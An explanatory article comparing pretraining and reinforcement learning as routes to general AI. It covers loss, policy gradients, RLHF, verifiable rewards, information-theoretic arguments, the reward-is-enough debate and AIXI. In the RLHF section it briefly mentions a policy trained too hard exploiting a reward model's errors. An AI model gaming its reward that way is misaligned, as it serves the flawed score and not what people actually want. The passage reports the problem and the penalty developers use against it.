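# Reinforcement learning, generative pretraining and the route to general AI

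## Two ways of training an AI and the dispute between them

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means setting the weights, and the developers of leading systems do it in two ways. They first use generative pretraining, in which the network predicts a vast body of text, code and other material piece by piece. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the network attempts tasks and they adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

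Researchers largely agree on how each method works. They disagree about which of the two is mainly responsible for a model's abilities, whether the two together can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether another method will be needed to supplement or replace them. The disagreement affects proposals to limit AI development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on such limits. The main measure, set out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, was how well a model predicts text. A limit based on this measure makes most sense if a model's abilities come from prediction. If training on reward also creates abilities, a developer could stay under the limit and still build a far more capable model.

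### Learning by prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The network after pretraining and before any further training is called the base model.

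The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the Walden sentence goes on with three tokens, "blue", "today" and a full stop, and the model had given them probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative natural logarithms are 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693. They add up to 4.159, so the loss is 1.386.

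Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens. If further training raised the probability of "blue" to 0.5, the loss would fall to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2. Most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an openly documented family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a perplexity of 250,624 and a loss of about 12.4.

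The same numbers measure compression. In base-2 logarithms, the three tokens take 2, 3 and 1 bits, so an ideal coding scheme built on the model's probabilities could store them in six bits. A better predictor therefore makes smaller files, which is why Pachocki uses "compressor" and "predictor" interchangeably.

Comparisons of loss need some care because the figure depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens. If another model split the same passage into two tokens instead of three and needed the same six bits in total, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 4, though it had predicted the passage equally well. The loss on real text also cannot reach zero, since writers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines, and OpenAI does not know the lowest loss possible. Pachocki also concedes that the measure misses progress outside pretraining. Letting a model write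 out its reasoning before it answers greatly improves what it can do but does not change its perplexity.

### Learning by reward

In RL, an agent is always in some state, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, illustrates this with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to a language model.

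| Term | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room's temperature | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | Switching the heater on or off | Writing the next token |
| Reward | 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, otherwise 0 | Usually 0 until the response ends, then a single score |
| Policy | The chance of switching the heater on at each temperature | The model's next-token probabilities |

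The last row matters for what follows because pretraining and RL act on the same weights. Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to human text, and RL then adjusts those probabilities as its policy. The two methods can therefore pull the weights in the same direction or in different ones.

Most RL on language models uses some form of the policy-gradient rule. Its simplest version, an algorithm called REINFORCE, changes the weights θ after each attempt by

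Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward is r, and α sets the size of the step. The baseline b is roughly the expected reward, so the update makes an action more likely only when r exceeds b.

In a simple example, a model must choose among three answers, A, B and C, of which only B is right. It gives each answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities, which start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It happens to pick B and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the update rule raises the score of the chosen answer by one minus its probability and lowers each of the others by its own probability. The scores therefore change by −0.5 for A, +0.7 for B and −0.2 for C. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials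 of the scores, these changes multiply the old probabilities by 0.61, 2.01 and 0.82. After rescaling to a total of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15, so one rewarded guess has nearly doubled the chance of picking B.

If the model had picked A instead, the reward would have been 0 and, without a baseline, the probabilities would not have changed. With a baseline of 0.3, the average reward under the old probabilities, picking A counts as 0.3 worse than expected. The probability of A then drops to 0.44, while B rises to 0.34 and C to 0.22. C rises even though it is just as wrong as A, because the reward indicates that A was a poor choice but doesn't identify a better one.

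### What the feedback contains

Prediction gives the model a target at every token. If the three-way choice had come up in pretraining, with B as the next token in the text, the scores would have changed by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, exactly as they did after the rewarded guess. In pretraining, though, the model gets this correction every time, whatever it would have chosen, while with reward it gets the correction only after trying B. If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs a thousand attempts on average to get its first reward.

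Long tasks add another difficulty, called credit assignment. A model may write thousands of tokens of working, make one mistake in the middle, and receive a single zero for the whole answer. Lambert explains that the simpler algorithms then apply that zero to every token, including those in the correct steps. Some developers train a second model to score each step, which reduces the difference between the two kinds of feedback. The scores used to train that model come from either human annotators or automatic estimates, which can be less accurate.

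By contrast, reinforcement learning does not require anyone to have written down a good answer, only that a person or program can recognize one. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, point out that recording every search, decision and revision behind a research report would be prohibitively expensive, whereas a model can try its own sequences of actions and learn from the results. It can also find a method that no person demonstrated. Scored attempts also provide information about failure, which pretraining contains little of because a next-token target never marks a plausible continuation as one to avoid.

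The source of the training data differs too. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the model's behavior doesn't affect what it is trained on next. In RL, the model produces its own data. As its policy improves, it reaches situations it could not reach before, but if it converges too early on a mediocre policy, it stops producing the attempts that could have corrected it. RL researchers describe this as the problem of balancing exploration and exploitation.

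### How developers make a frontier model

The leading companies disclose only part of how they train their models, so the fullest accounts are of open models. The largest model in the *K2-Horizon* family has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its makers pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. About 10 trillion of these tokens are synthetic, meaning AI systems wrote or rewrote them. Pretraining took most of the computing power.

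Developers call the next stage midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard part of frontier models, but says little has been published about it. The loss is the same as before, but the data are chosen more selectively. For the K2 flagship, the data totaled about 1.9 trillion tokens and included long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents using tools. The length of text the model could take in at once also grew to 512,000 tokens.

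At this point the network can only continue a text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on good responses to many requests. It uses the same next-token loss as before, but counts only the tokens of the response. This is prediction rather than RL, although it is part of post-training, the name for all the steps that turn a base model into a finished one.

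Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for qualities that people can recognize more easily than define, such as helpfulness or tone. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. From their choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives every response a score r, on the assumption that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores thus mean that annotators are equally likely to prefer either response, and a lead of one point means they should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time. The language model then writes new responses, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy trained too hard to raise its scores learns to exploit its errors. To limit this, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows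 as the policy moves away from its starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT, established this sequence with about 10,000 example responses, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, so no model of human taste is needed. When the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, it works through the problem and states a result. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the result is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs tests. A common way to set the baseline is to let the model attempt the same question several times and compare each attempt's reward with the average of the others. If one attempt in four succeeds, the other three average 0, so the success counts as +1. Each failure is compared with an average of 1/3, so it counts as −1/3. If all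 four succeed or all four fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so developers look for questions that the model gets right some of the time. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of training prominent. Both are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

The order of these stages varies. DeepSeek's developers fine-tuned on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, ran large-scale RLVR, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a round of RL that used both checkable answers and human preferences. The K2 team went straight from midtraining to RL. It trained five specialists in parallel, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. It then merged their weights and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Its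 account lists no separate RLHF stage. Other developers in 2026 train about ten specialists, then teach a single model to match all of them.

This two-part scheme is also used for models that generate images and video. They first learn to reproduce existing material, and *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) documents a fast-growing literature on tuning them afterwards by reward.

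The stages also overlap, which makes it harder to credit one of them with a given ability. Midtraining data now includes records of agents at work, which the model learns from through the next-token loss. When models that have gone through RL write synthetic text, a new model trained on that text takes in the results of reward, even though its own training is formally only prediction.

### What AGI and paradigm mean here

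AGI here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers disagree about whether the comparison should be with a typical adult or the best expert in each field, and about whether a system must be able to learn an unfamiliar job over weeks or months, as a new employee does. Today's models can use the information in a conversation, but their weights normally stay fixed after training. A definition that requires lasting learning on the job therefore excludes present systems, however capable they are.

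Here, "paradigm" means the training objective, kind of model and source of data that most leading work shares at a given time. Sang and colleagues, for example, use the word differently, to describe the shift from agents that depend on hand-written control programs to models that have learned to plan and use tools themselves.

A paradigm change can be narrow or broad. In a narrow change, developers adopt a new training objective and keep the rest. The rise of RLVR was a narrow change. The reward was new to most language-model training, but the networks were still Transformers, the design Google researchers introduced in 2017, and developers still trained them before releasing them. A broad change would bring in a different kind of model, or continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use without losing its earlier skills. Much disagreement comes from this distinction. Two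 researchers who agree on every fact and forecast may still disagree about whether the field has had a new paradigm since ChatGPT, because one means a narrow change and the other a broad one.

### Four answers

A person can consistently hold more than one of the following positions, because which method contributes more to general AI is a separate question from whether the two methods are enough to reach it.

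- Prediction supplies general ability, and RL brings it out. In this account, which is Pachocki's, pretraining creates the capabilities that a model has, and rewards, like careful prompts, draw out the ones that people want.

- Learning from experience is the route to general intelligence, and human data are a detour. A system that absorbs what people have written takes on the limits of what they know, whereas one that acts and observes the consequences can keep discovering things for itself.

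- The present combination suffices. More computing power, better data and a wider range of tasks with usable rewards will carry it to AGI; Sholto Douglas of Anthropic came close to this view when he told Patel, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), that RL can bring language models to expert human performance given the right feedback loop.

- Something further is missing, and more of the same training will not supply it. The candidates include lasting memory and continuous learning, both of which appear in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), alongside an admission that the author does not know what the missing piece is.

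## Arguments for prediction and arguments for reward

### What a model must learn in order to predict

Much of the case for prediction goes back to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. He explained it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues, in which the detective announces the culprit's name on the last page. A reader or a model would have to solve the crime to predict that name reliably.

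The general argument for prediction starts from the premise that what people write depends on the facts of the world and on their own aims and feelings, so Sutskever calls text a "projection" of all this. Simple statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, lower the loss only so far. To lower it further, a network has to represent whatever produced the text. A network that predicts internet text very well must therefore contain a model of the world, and each gain in accuracy makes that model more detailed. In this account, later training shapes the network's behavior without adding knowledge.

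Sutskever had some early evidence. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favorable. The network learned this without labels, because knowing a review's sentiment helps predict what comes next.

The conclusion is safer for a perfect predictor than for a real one. A real network can guess the culprit from simpler cues, such as crime writers' habit of choosing a character nobody suspects. Following the clues would also reduce the average loss only slightly. If it raised the probability of the right name from one in eight to one in two, the loss on that name would fall by two bits, or just 0.00002 bits per token over a 100,000-token novel. But the same skill would help with many other texts, and the gains add up over trillions of training tokens. The argument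 shows what a network could learn to lower its loss, but only tests of actual models can establish how much of this a given network has learned.

Sutskever's remark that later training adds no knowledge should also be read in the context of early 2023, when RL on language models mostly meant RLHF and the first reasoning models were more than a year away. He did not think that prediction was the whole route to AGI, either. That year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the existing paradigm to go very far, but that the next one would probably integrate it with older ideas.

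### How much information each kind of feedback carries

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a different case for prediction in a lecture at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016. He estimated how much feedback a machine gets from one sample. In pure RL it gets an occasional reward, worth a few bits. In supervised learning, where people label the data, it gets between 10 and 10,000 bits. A machine that predicts missing parts of its input, such as the next frames of a video, gets millions. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which prediction is the cake, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. By these figures, only prediction provides enough information to set the many weights in a large network.

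The figure of millions of bits per sample overstates how much useful information a sample contains, because most of the detail in a video frame, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, reveals little about how the world works. LeCun later objected to models that try to generate all of it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated lower figures for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, learning which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, the model can predict the text well enough that each token provides about 3 bits.

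With a pass/fail reward, the amount depends on the model's chance of success, p. An attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. When success and failure are equally likely, that is exactly 1 bit. When the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, each success is a great surprise and carries 6.64 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

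The formula does not depend on the length of the attempt. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it gets its result, it receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord thought that training on the hardest tasks of 2025 would take a million tokens per attempt, which lowers this limit by another factor of 100.

Patel extended the calculation in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. For a one-token answer, he compared what the model would learn from the result of a guess with what it would learn from being shown the right answer.

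| Model's chance of giving the right answer | Average bits from learning whether its guess was right | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.61 |

Patel also assumed, from the way loss falls with computing power, that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. On that assumption, pass/fail results provide little information throughout a model's improvement from one success in 100,000 to one in ten, and RL becomes informative only near the end.

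His graph also seemed to show RL overtaking prediction once the success rate passes 50 percent. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay pointed out that this never happens, and that the graph suggested it because Patel had compared an average over all outcomes with the figure for a single one. In a choice among three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average. A model that guesses according to those probabilities and learns only whether it was right gets 0.91 bits on average.

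### Why fewer bits can be more useful

RL works well on language models, although it would hardly work if only the number of bits mattered. It can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay. Strong gains sometimes appear after ten steps, while pretraining would achieve almost nothing in that many.

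The essay's explanation is that most of the information in next-token prediction is unrelated to any particular task, while a pass or fail on a programming problem concerns only whether the program works. Patel adds that even when a text contains the solution to a problem, it rarely includes the wrong turns and corrections that led there. Ord concedes much of this, noting that some of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, and that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements. A reward that gives credit for partial success would also carry more than one bit.

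The essay's evidence from fine-tuning is less convincing. Developers can collect a model's own successful attempts and fine-tune the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This gives feedback on every token but works less well than RL, which the essay attributes to irrelevant detail in those tokens. But REINFORCE without a baseline also learns only from successes, and one step of fine-tuning on a fresh success changes the weights in exactly the same way, so both methods learn the same irrelevant detail. RL's advantage must therefore come from something else, most likely the baseline, which lets the model learn from failures, and the steady supply of new attempts.

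Ord, Patel and the essay agree that RL needs a strong model to start from. A few bits of well-targeted information can adjust a model that already succeeds occasionally, but they can't teach a model English from scratch. The essay attributes the growth of midtraining to this limit, since midtraining raises the success rate on new kinds of tasks until RL has some successes to reinforce. LeCun's comparison therefore explains well why developers pretrain first, but it doesn't show that RL contributes little, because a small change to the weights can make a large difference to what a model can do.

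Ord suspects that the shortage of information in RL limits the breadth of a model's abilities rather than their depth. In pretraining, a model learns about fashion and Ming dynasty politics whether or not its developers care about them. In RL it improves at the tasks they choose, so he expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that surprised even the makers of GPT-3 and GPT-4. He cites Google DeepMind's early game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. When Patel raised a version of this point in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton, one of the founders of RL, replied that the researchers had never set out to train one agent for all the games, and that deep learning in general has no reliable way to make what a network learns in one situation carry over well to others.

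Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind this thin. Even if the estimate is right, low information per token is not enough to explain it, because a method that is always 10,000 times less efficient needs more computing power at the start but should still gain as much from each further tenfold increase.

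### Whether maximizing reward is enough

In 2021 Sutton and three other RL researchers, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its associated abilities can arise from an agent's efforts to maximize reward. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) recounts their example of a squirrel whose reward is to keep its hunger low. While there are nuts on the trees, the squirrel needs only good senses and nimble movement. To eat in winter, it must also plan where to store nuts, remember the places and keep other animals from stealing them.

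The argument in "Reward is enough" has the same structure as Sutskever's, with reward in place of accurate prediction. In a complicated environment, an agent can earn a great deal of reward only if it has many abilities. A good enough learner will earn that much, so it will acquire those abilities, even if the reward itself is very simple. "Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects, and suggests that it might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and founding a pebble-collecting company.

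The hypothesis also has the same gap, because trial and error may not find an ability even if it would be rewarded. An agent that starts with random movements will not found a company by accident, and reward cannot reinforce anything of the kind until the agent does it. By Patel's arithmetic, each attempt at a success rate that low gives almost no information. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that the case for it consists mostly of repeating that reward would explain whatever animals are observed to do. A footnote that Silver and Sutton added in 2025 broadens the hypothesis further by allowing the environment to contain people and the reward to come from human feedback, which would include much of how developers already train chatbots.

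The most detailed reply comes from other RL researchers, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but dispute that reward can be a single number, because animals and useful machines have to balance several aims. Combining those aims in a weighted sum can rule out some good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4 and one of the extreme policies gets at least 5, so an agent that maximizes the sum never chooses the balanced policy.

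This is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single-number rewards in general, because a developer could define the reward as the smaller of the two scores, and the balanced policy would then earn the highest reward. But even with such a reward, Vamplew and colleagues argue, an agent that sees only the combined reward can't tell which aim it served, so it has to learn afresh when priorities change. An agent that sees the separate scores can adapt almost at once. They also note that describing a squirrel as maximizing survival doesn't tell an engineer how to build a reward that would produce a squirrel. Evolution may have had one criterion, reproduction, but it produced animals with separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, which matter at different times and over different periods.

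Vamplew and colleagues want a richer reward, so their argument doesn't favor prediction over reward. Glukhov (2022) goes further in *Reward is not enough*, denying that maximizing reward can explain knowledge, perception, language or imitation.

### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use the case for reward to criticize how developers train language models. They grant that imitating people can bring a system to a competent human level across a huge range of tasks. But they argue that human data doesn't contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet, and that developers are using up the data that could still improve a strong model. They conclude that going well beyond people requires another source of data that improves as the system does, which an agent's own experience can provide.

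Silver and Sutton find a similar limit in human judgment. If an expert scores an agent's proposal before anyone tries it, the agent cannot discover a good strategy that the expert undervalues. Human feedback can also be what they call a grounded reward, one that comes from the consequences. For example, someone can eat a cake and report that it was good, instead of reading the recipe and predicting that it will be dry.

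Their proposed agents differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways.

- They learn in one continuous stream of experience over months or years, where a chatbot carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next.
- They act and observe through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards come from measured results, such as a student's exam scores or a user's resting heart rate.
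- They plan and reason in ways they have learned from experience, partly with a world model that predicts the effects of their actions, and need not copy human reasoning.

Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can extend human data, but weaker evidence that a system can do without human data. The evidence also comes from a field where a program can check every attempt. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could use carbon dioxide levels as its reward, but those levels would take years to respond and would depend on much besides the agent's actions. They partly address this with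 a world model, which can learn from every observation without waiting for the reward.

Silver has since founded a company to pursue this approach. But the claim about a ceiling conflates three limits. A system trained on human data might be unable to exceed any one of the people it learned from, or their combined knowledge, or what that knowledge implies but nobody has yet worked out.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the lowest of these limits with chess. They trained small Transformers, with 50 million weights, to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. They gave the networks no board, rules or reward. Each network trained only on games by players rated below a cutoff of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength, counting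 a game as lost if the network failed five times to produce a legal move.

The networks trained on players below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached a rating of roughly 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from. They did so only at a low temperature, which concentrates a model's choices on the options it gives the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting. A perfect imitator that plays each move as often as its teachers do has their average strength, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low temperature, it plays the move that most of them favor. Suppose three players each find the best move 60 percent of the time and otherwise make different mistakes. A model that always plays their most common move finds the best move every time, while one that copies the mixture finds it only 60 percent of the time.

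Analysis of the games fitted this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average. The gain came mainly from large improvements in a few positions where a weak player might blunder. The network trained on players below 1,500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' moves, which leaves fewer errors to cancel out, though they could measure variety only in positions that occur often.

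An imitator can therefore outplay all of its teachers, but it does so by removing their errors, and Zhang and colleagues state that the result is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. In 2023, Sutskever suggested to Patel that a good enough predictor could extrapolate from ordinary people to what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. The chess experiment doesn't test this, because the vote succeeded only where the best move was already the most popular. AI systems' proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026 do go beyond what people knew, but those systems were language models trained with RL as well as pretraining, so we can't tell from the proofs what prediction alone would have achieved.

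### Whether a language model has a goal

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton went beyond the paper with Silver and argued that language models are the wrong place to start. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A goal makes some actions better than others, so an agent can find out from experience whether its beliefs were right. Sutton argues that a model trained to predict text has no such goal, because its predictions don't change anything in the world. It also can't test its beliefs this way, because it learns what a person would say, not what would happen. He concludes that it has no real knowledge, and therefore no prior knowledge for later learning to build on.

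Patel first suggested that next-token prediction was the goal, which Sutton rejected for the reason just given. Patel's better reply was that developers had already given language models the goal of solving mathematics problems, and that the models had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that doing mathematics means working out consequences, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by observing it. With that answer he limits what the example shows, but he also gives up his general claim. When a program checks the answer, there is a right thing to say by Sutton's own definition. Experience can then confirm or correct the pretrained model's first guess, which is what he asks of prior knowledge.

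Sutton's complaint about learning after training is harder to answer. A language model may be wrong about how a user will respond, but the error does not change its weights. Patel pointed out that models do revise their approach within a conversation. Sutton replied that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it must keep learning about the particular people and places it deals with. This is an argument for continual learning, which could in principle follow pretraining. Sutton's case against combining the two was mainly historical. He said that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those who relied on methods that scale, though he described his explanation for this as speculation.

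Sutton's own design relies on prediction more than the dispute suggests. When Patel asked how a reward could carry enough information to teach someone a new job, Sutton answered that an agent learns from all its observations, not only the reward. His agent has a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a way of perceiving its situation, and a world model. The world model learns from what happens after each action, and the reward is a small but crucial part of what it predicts. This is close to LeCun's cake analogy, in which prediction provides most of the feedback. The remaining disagreement is over whether the system should predict other people's words or the results of its own actions.

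Sutton and Patel both argued from how animals and people learn. Sutton sees no imitation in the way infants wave their hands and move their eyes, and he notes that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. No individual could work out all the steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error. The evidence from AI fits neither view well. Patel noted that models can solve mathematics problems that almost no animal could attempt, yet they lack the continual learning that all mammals have.

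Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, responded to Sutton in October 2025 that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so because evolution has already shaped its brain. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they use pretraining as a rough substitute, which Karpathy called "crappy evolution". Evolution and pretraining both provide a starting point, but they provide very different things. The human genome has about three billion base pairs of two bits each, or about 6 billion bits, while Ord estimates that GPT-4's weights can hold about 30 trillion bits. Genes have room for instincts and a way of learning, but not for the quantity of facts that a language model learns from text.

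Karpathy was also dissatisfied with RL. He compared it to sucking supervision through a straw, because minutes of work, including any mistakes, receive only a single number at the end. A person would review the work and decide which parts had helped. He still considered RL better than earlier methods, but expected AI to need others too.

Patel also questioned whether imitation and RL are different kinds of learning. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and is then adjusted using the actual token, which he called "very short-horizon RL". The comparison is exact for a single correct prediction, since both methods then make the same update, but it fails when the prediction is wrong, because only pretraining supplies the right answer.

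## Mathematical results that join prediction and reward

Sutton's proposed agent predicts the results of its actions and uses reward to choose which to take. Theorists worked out an ideal version of such an agent long before large language models existed, and later proofs connect prediction and reward in other ways. How much each proof matters to the dispute depends on its assumptions.

### AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power

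The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and still chooses its actions as well as it can, in 2000 and explained it at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). He built it from two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows how its environment works. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, deals with unknown environments by weighting every program that could have produced the observations so far, with more weight on shorter programs.

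At step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^−ℓ(q)

where the square brackets show what each operation ranges over.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ | The agent's action at step k |
| eₖ | What the agent receives after that action: an observation and a reward rₖ |
| m | The last step of the agent's life |
| q | Any program that outputs e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ |
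| ℓ(q) | The length of that program in bits |
| Σ | A sum over all possibilities |
| max, arg max | The highest value that any action gives, and the action that gives it |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A future's relative probability is the total weight of the programs that would produce it. AIXI multiplies this probability by the future's total reward and adds up the results for all the futures that could follow each action, assuming that it will also act as well as possible at every later step.

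Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Both predict rewards as well as other observations. Under the shorter program, going left will earn 1 and going right will earn 0. Under the longer one, going left will earn 0 and going right will earn 10. AIXI chooses only by expected reward, which is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so it goes right, even though left is better under the more probable program. If it then observes something that the shorter program would not have produced, that program drops out of the sum. All of AIXI's learning works this way.

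Nobody can run AIXI, because its sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the standard definition with an unlimited future cannot even be approximated by running more and more programs for longer and longer until the chosen action stops changing. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and increasingly precise estimates never establish that they are equal. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and defines future value slightly differently, can be approximated this way, but nobody can tell when the approximation has become good enough.

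Hutter's bounded version considers only agents whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps per action. It needs about t · 2^l steps. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^l is more than 10^30. Much rougher approximations can be run in practice. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

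AIXI is also optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more, but in a particular environment, another agent may do better. Hutter gives the example of two environments where the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure. The action that succeeds in one fails in the other, so no agent can do well in both. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many actions earns a reward, and the agent can find it only by trying them. With a million actions, AIXI could fail 999,999 times, so even an ideal agent faces the shortage of information in pass/fail rewards that Ord and Patel described.

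Another weakness is that a program's length depends on the programming language. This matters little for pure prediction in the long run, because the predictor sees what happens whatever it guessed. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a starting set of weights under which any departure from some chosen policy probably brings zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to that policy unless it already expects very little future reward, so it never learns that other actions could bring reward too.

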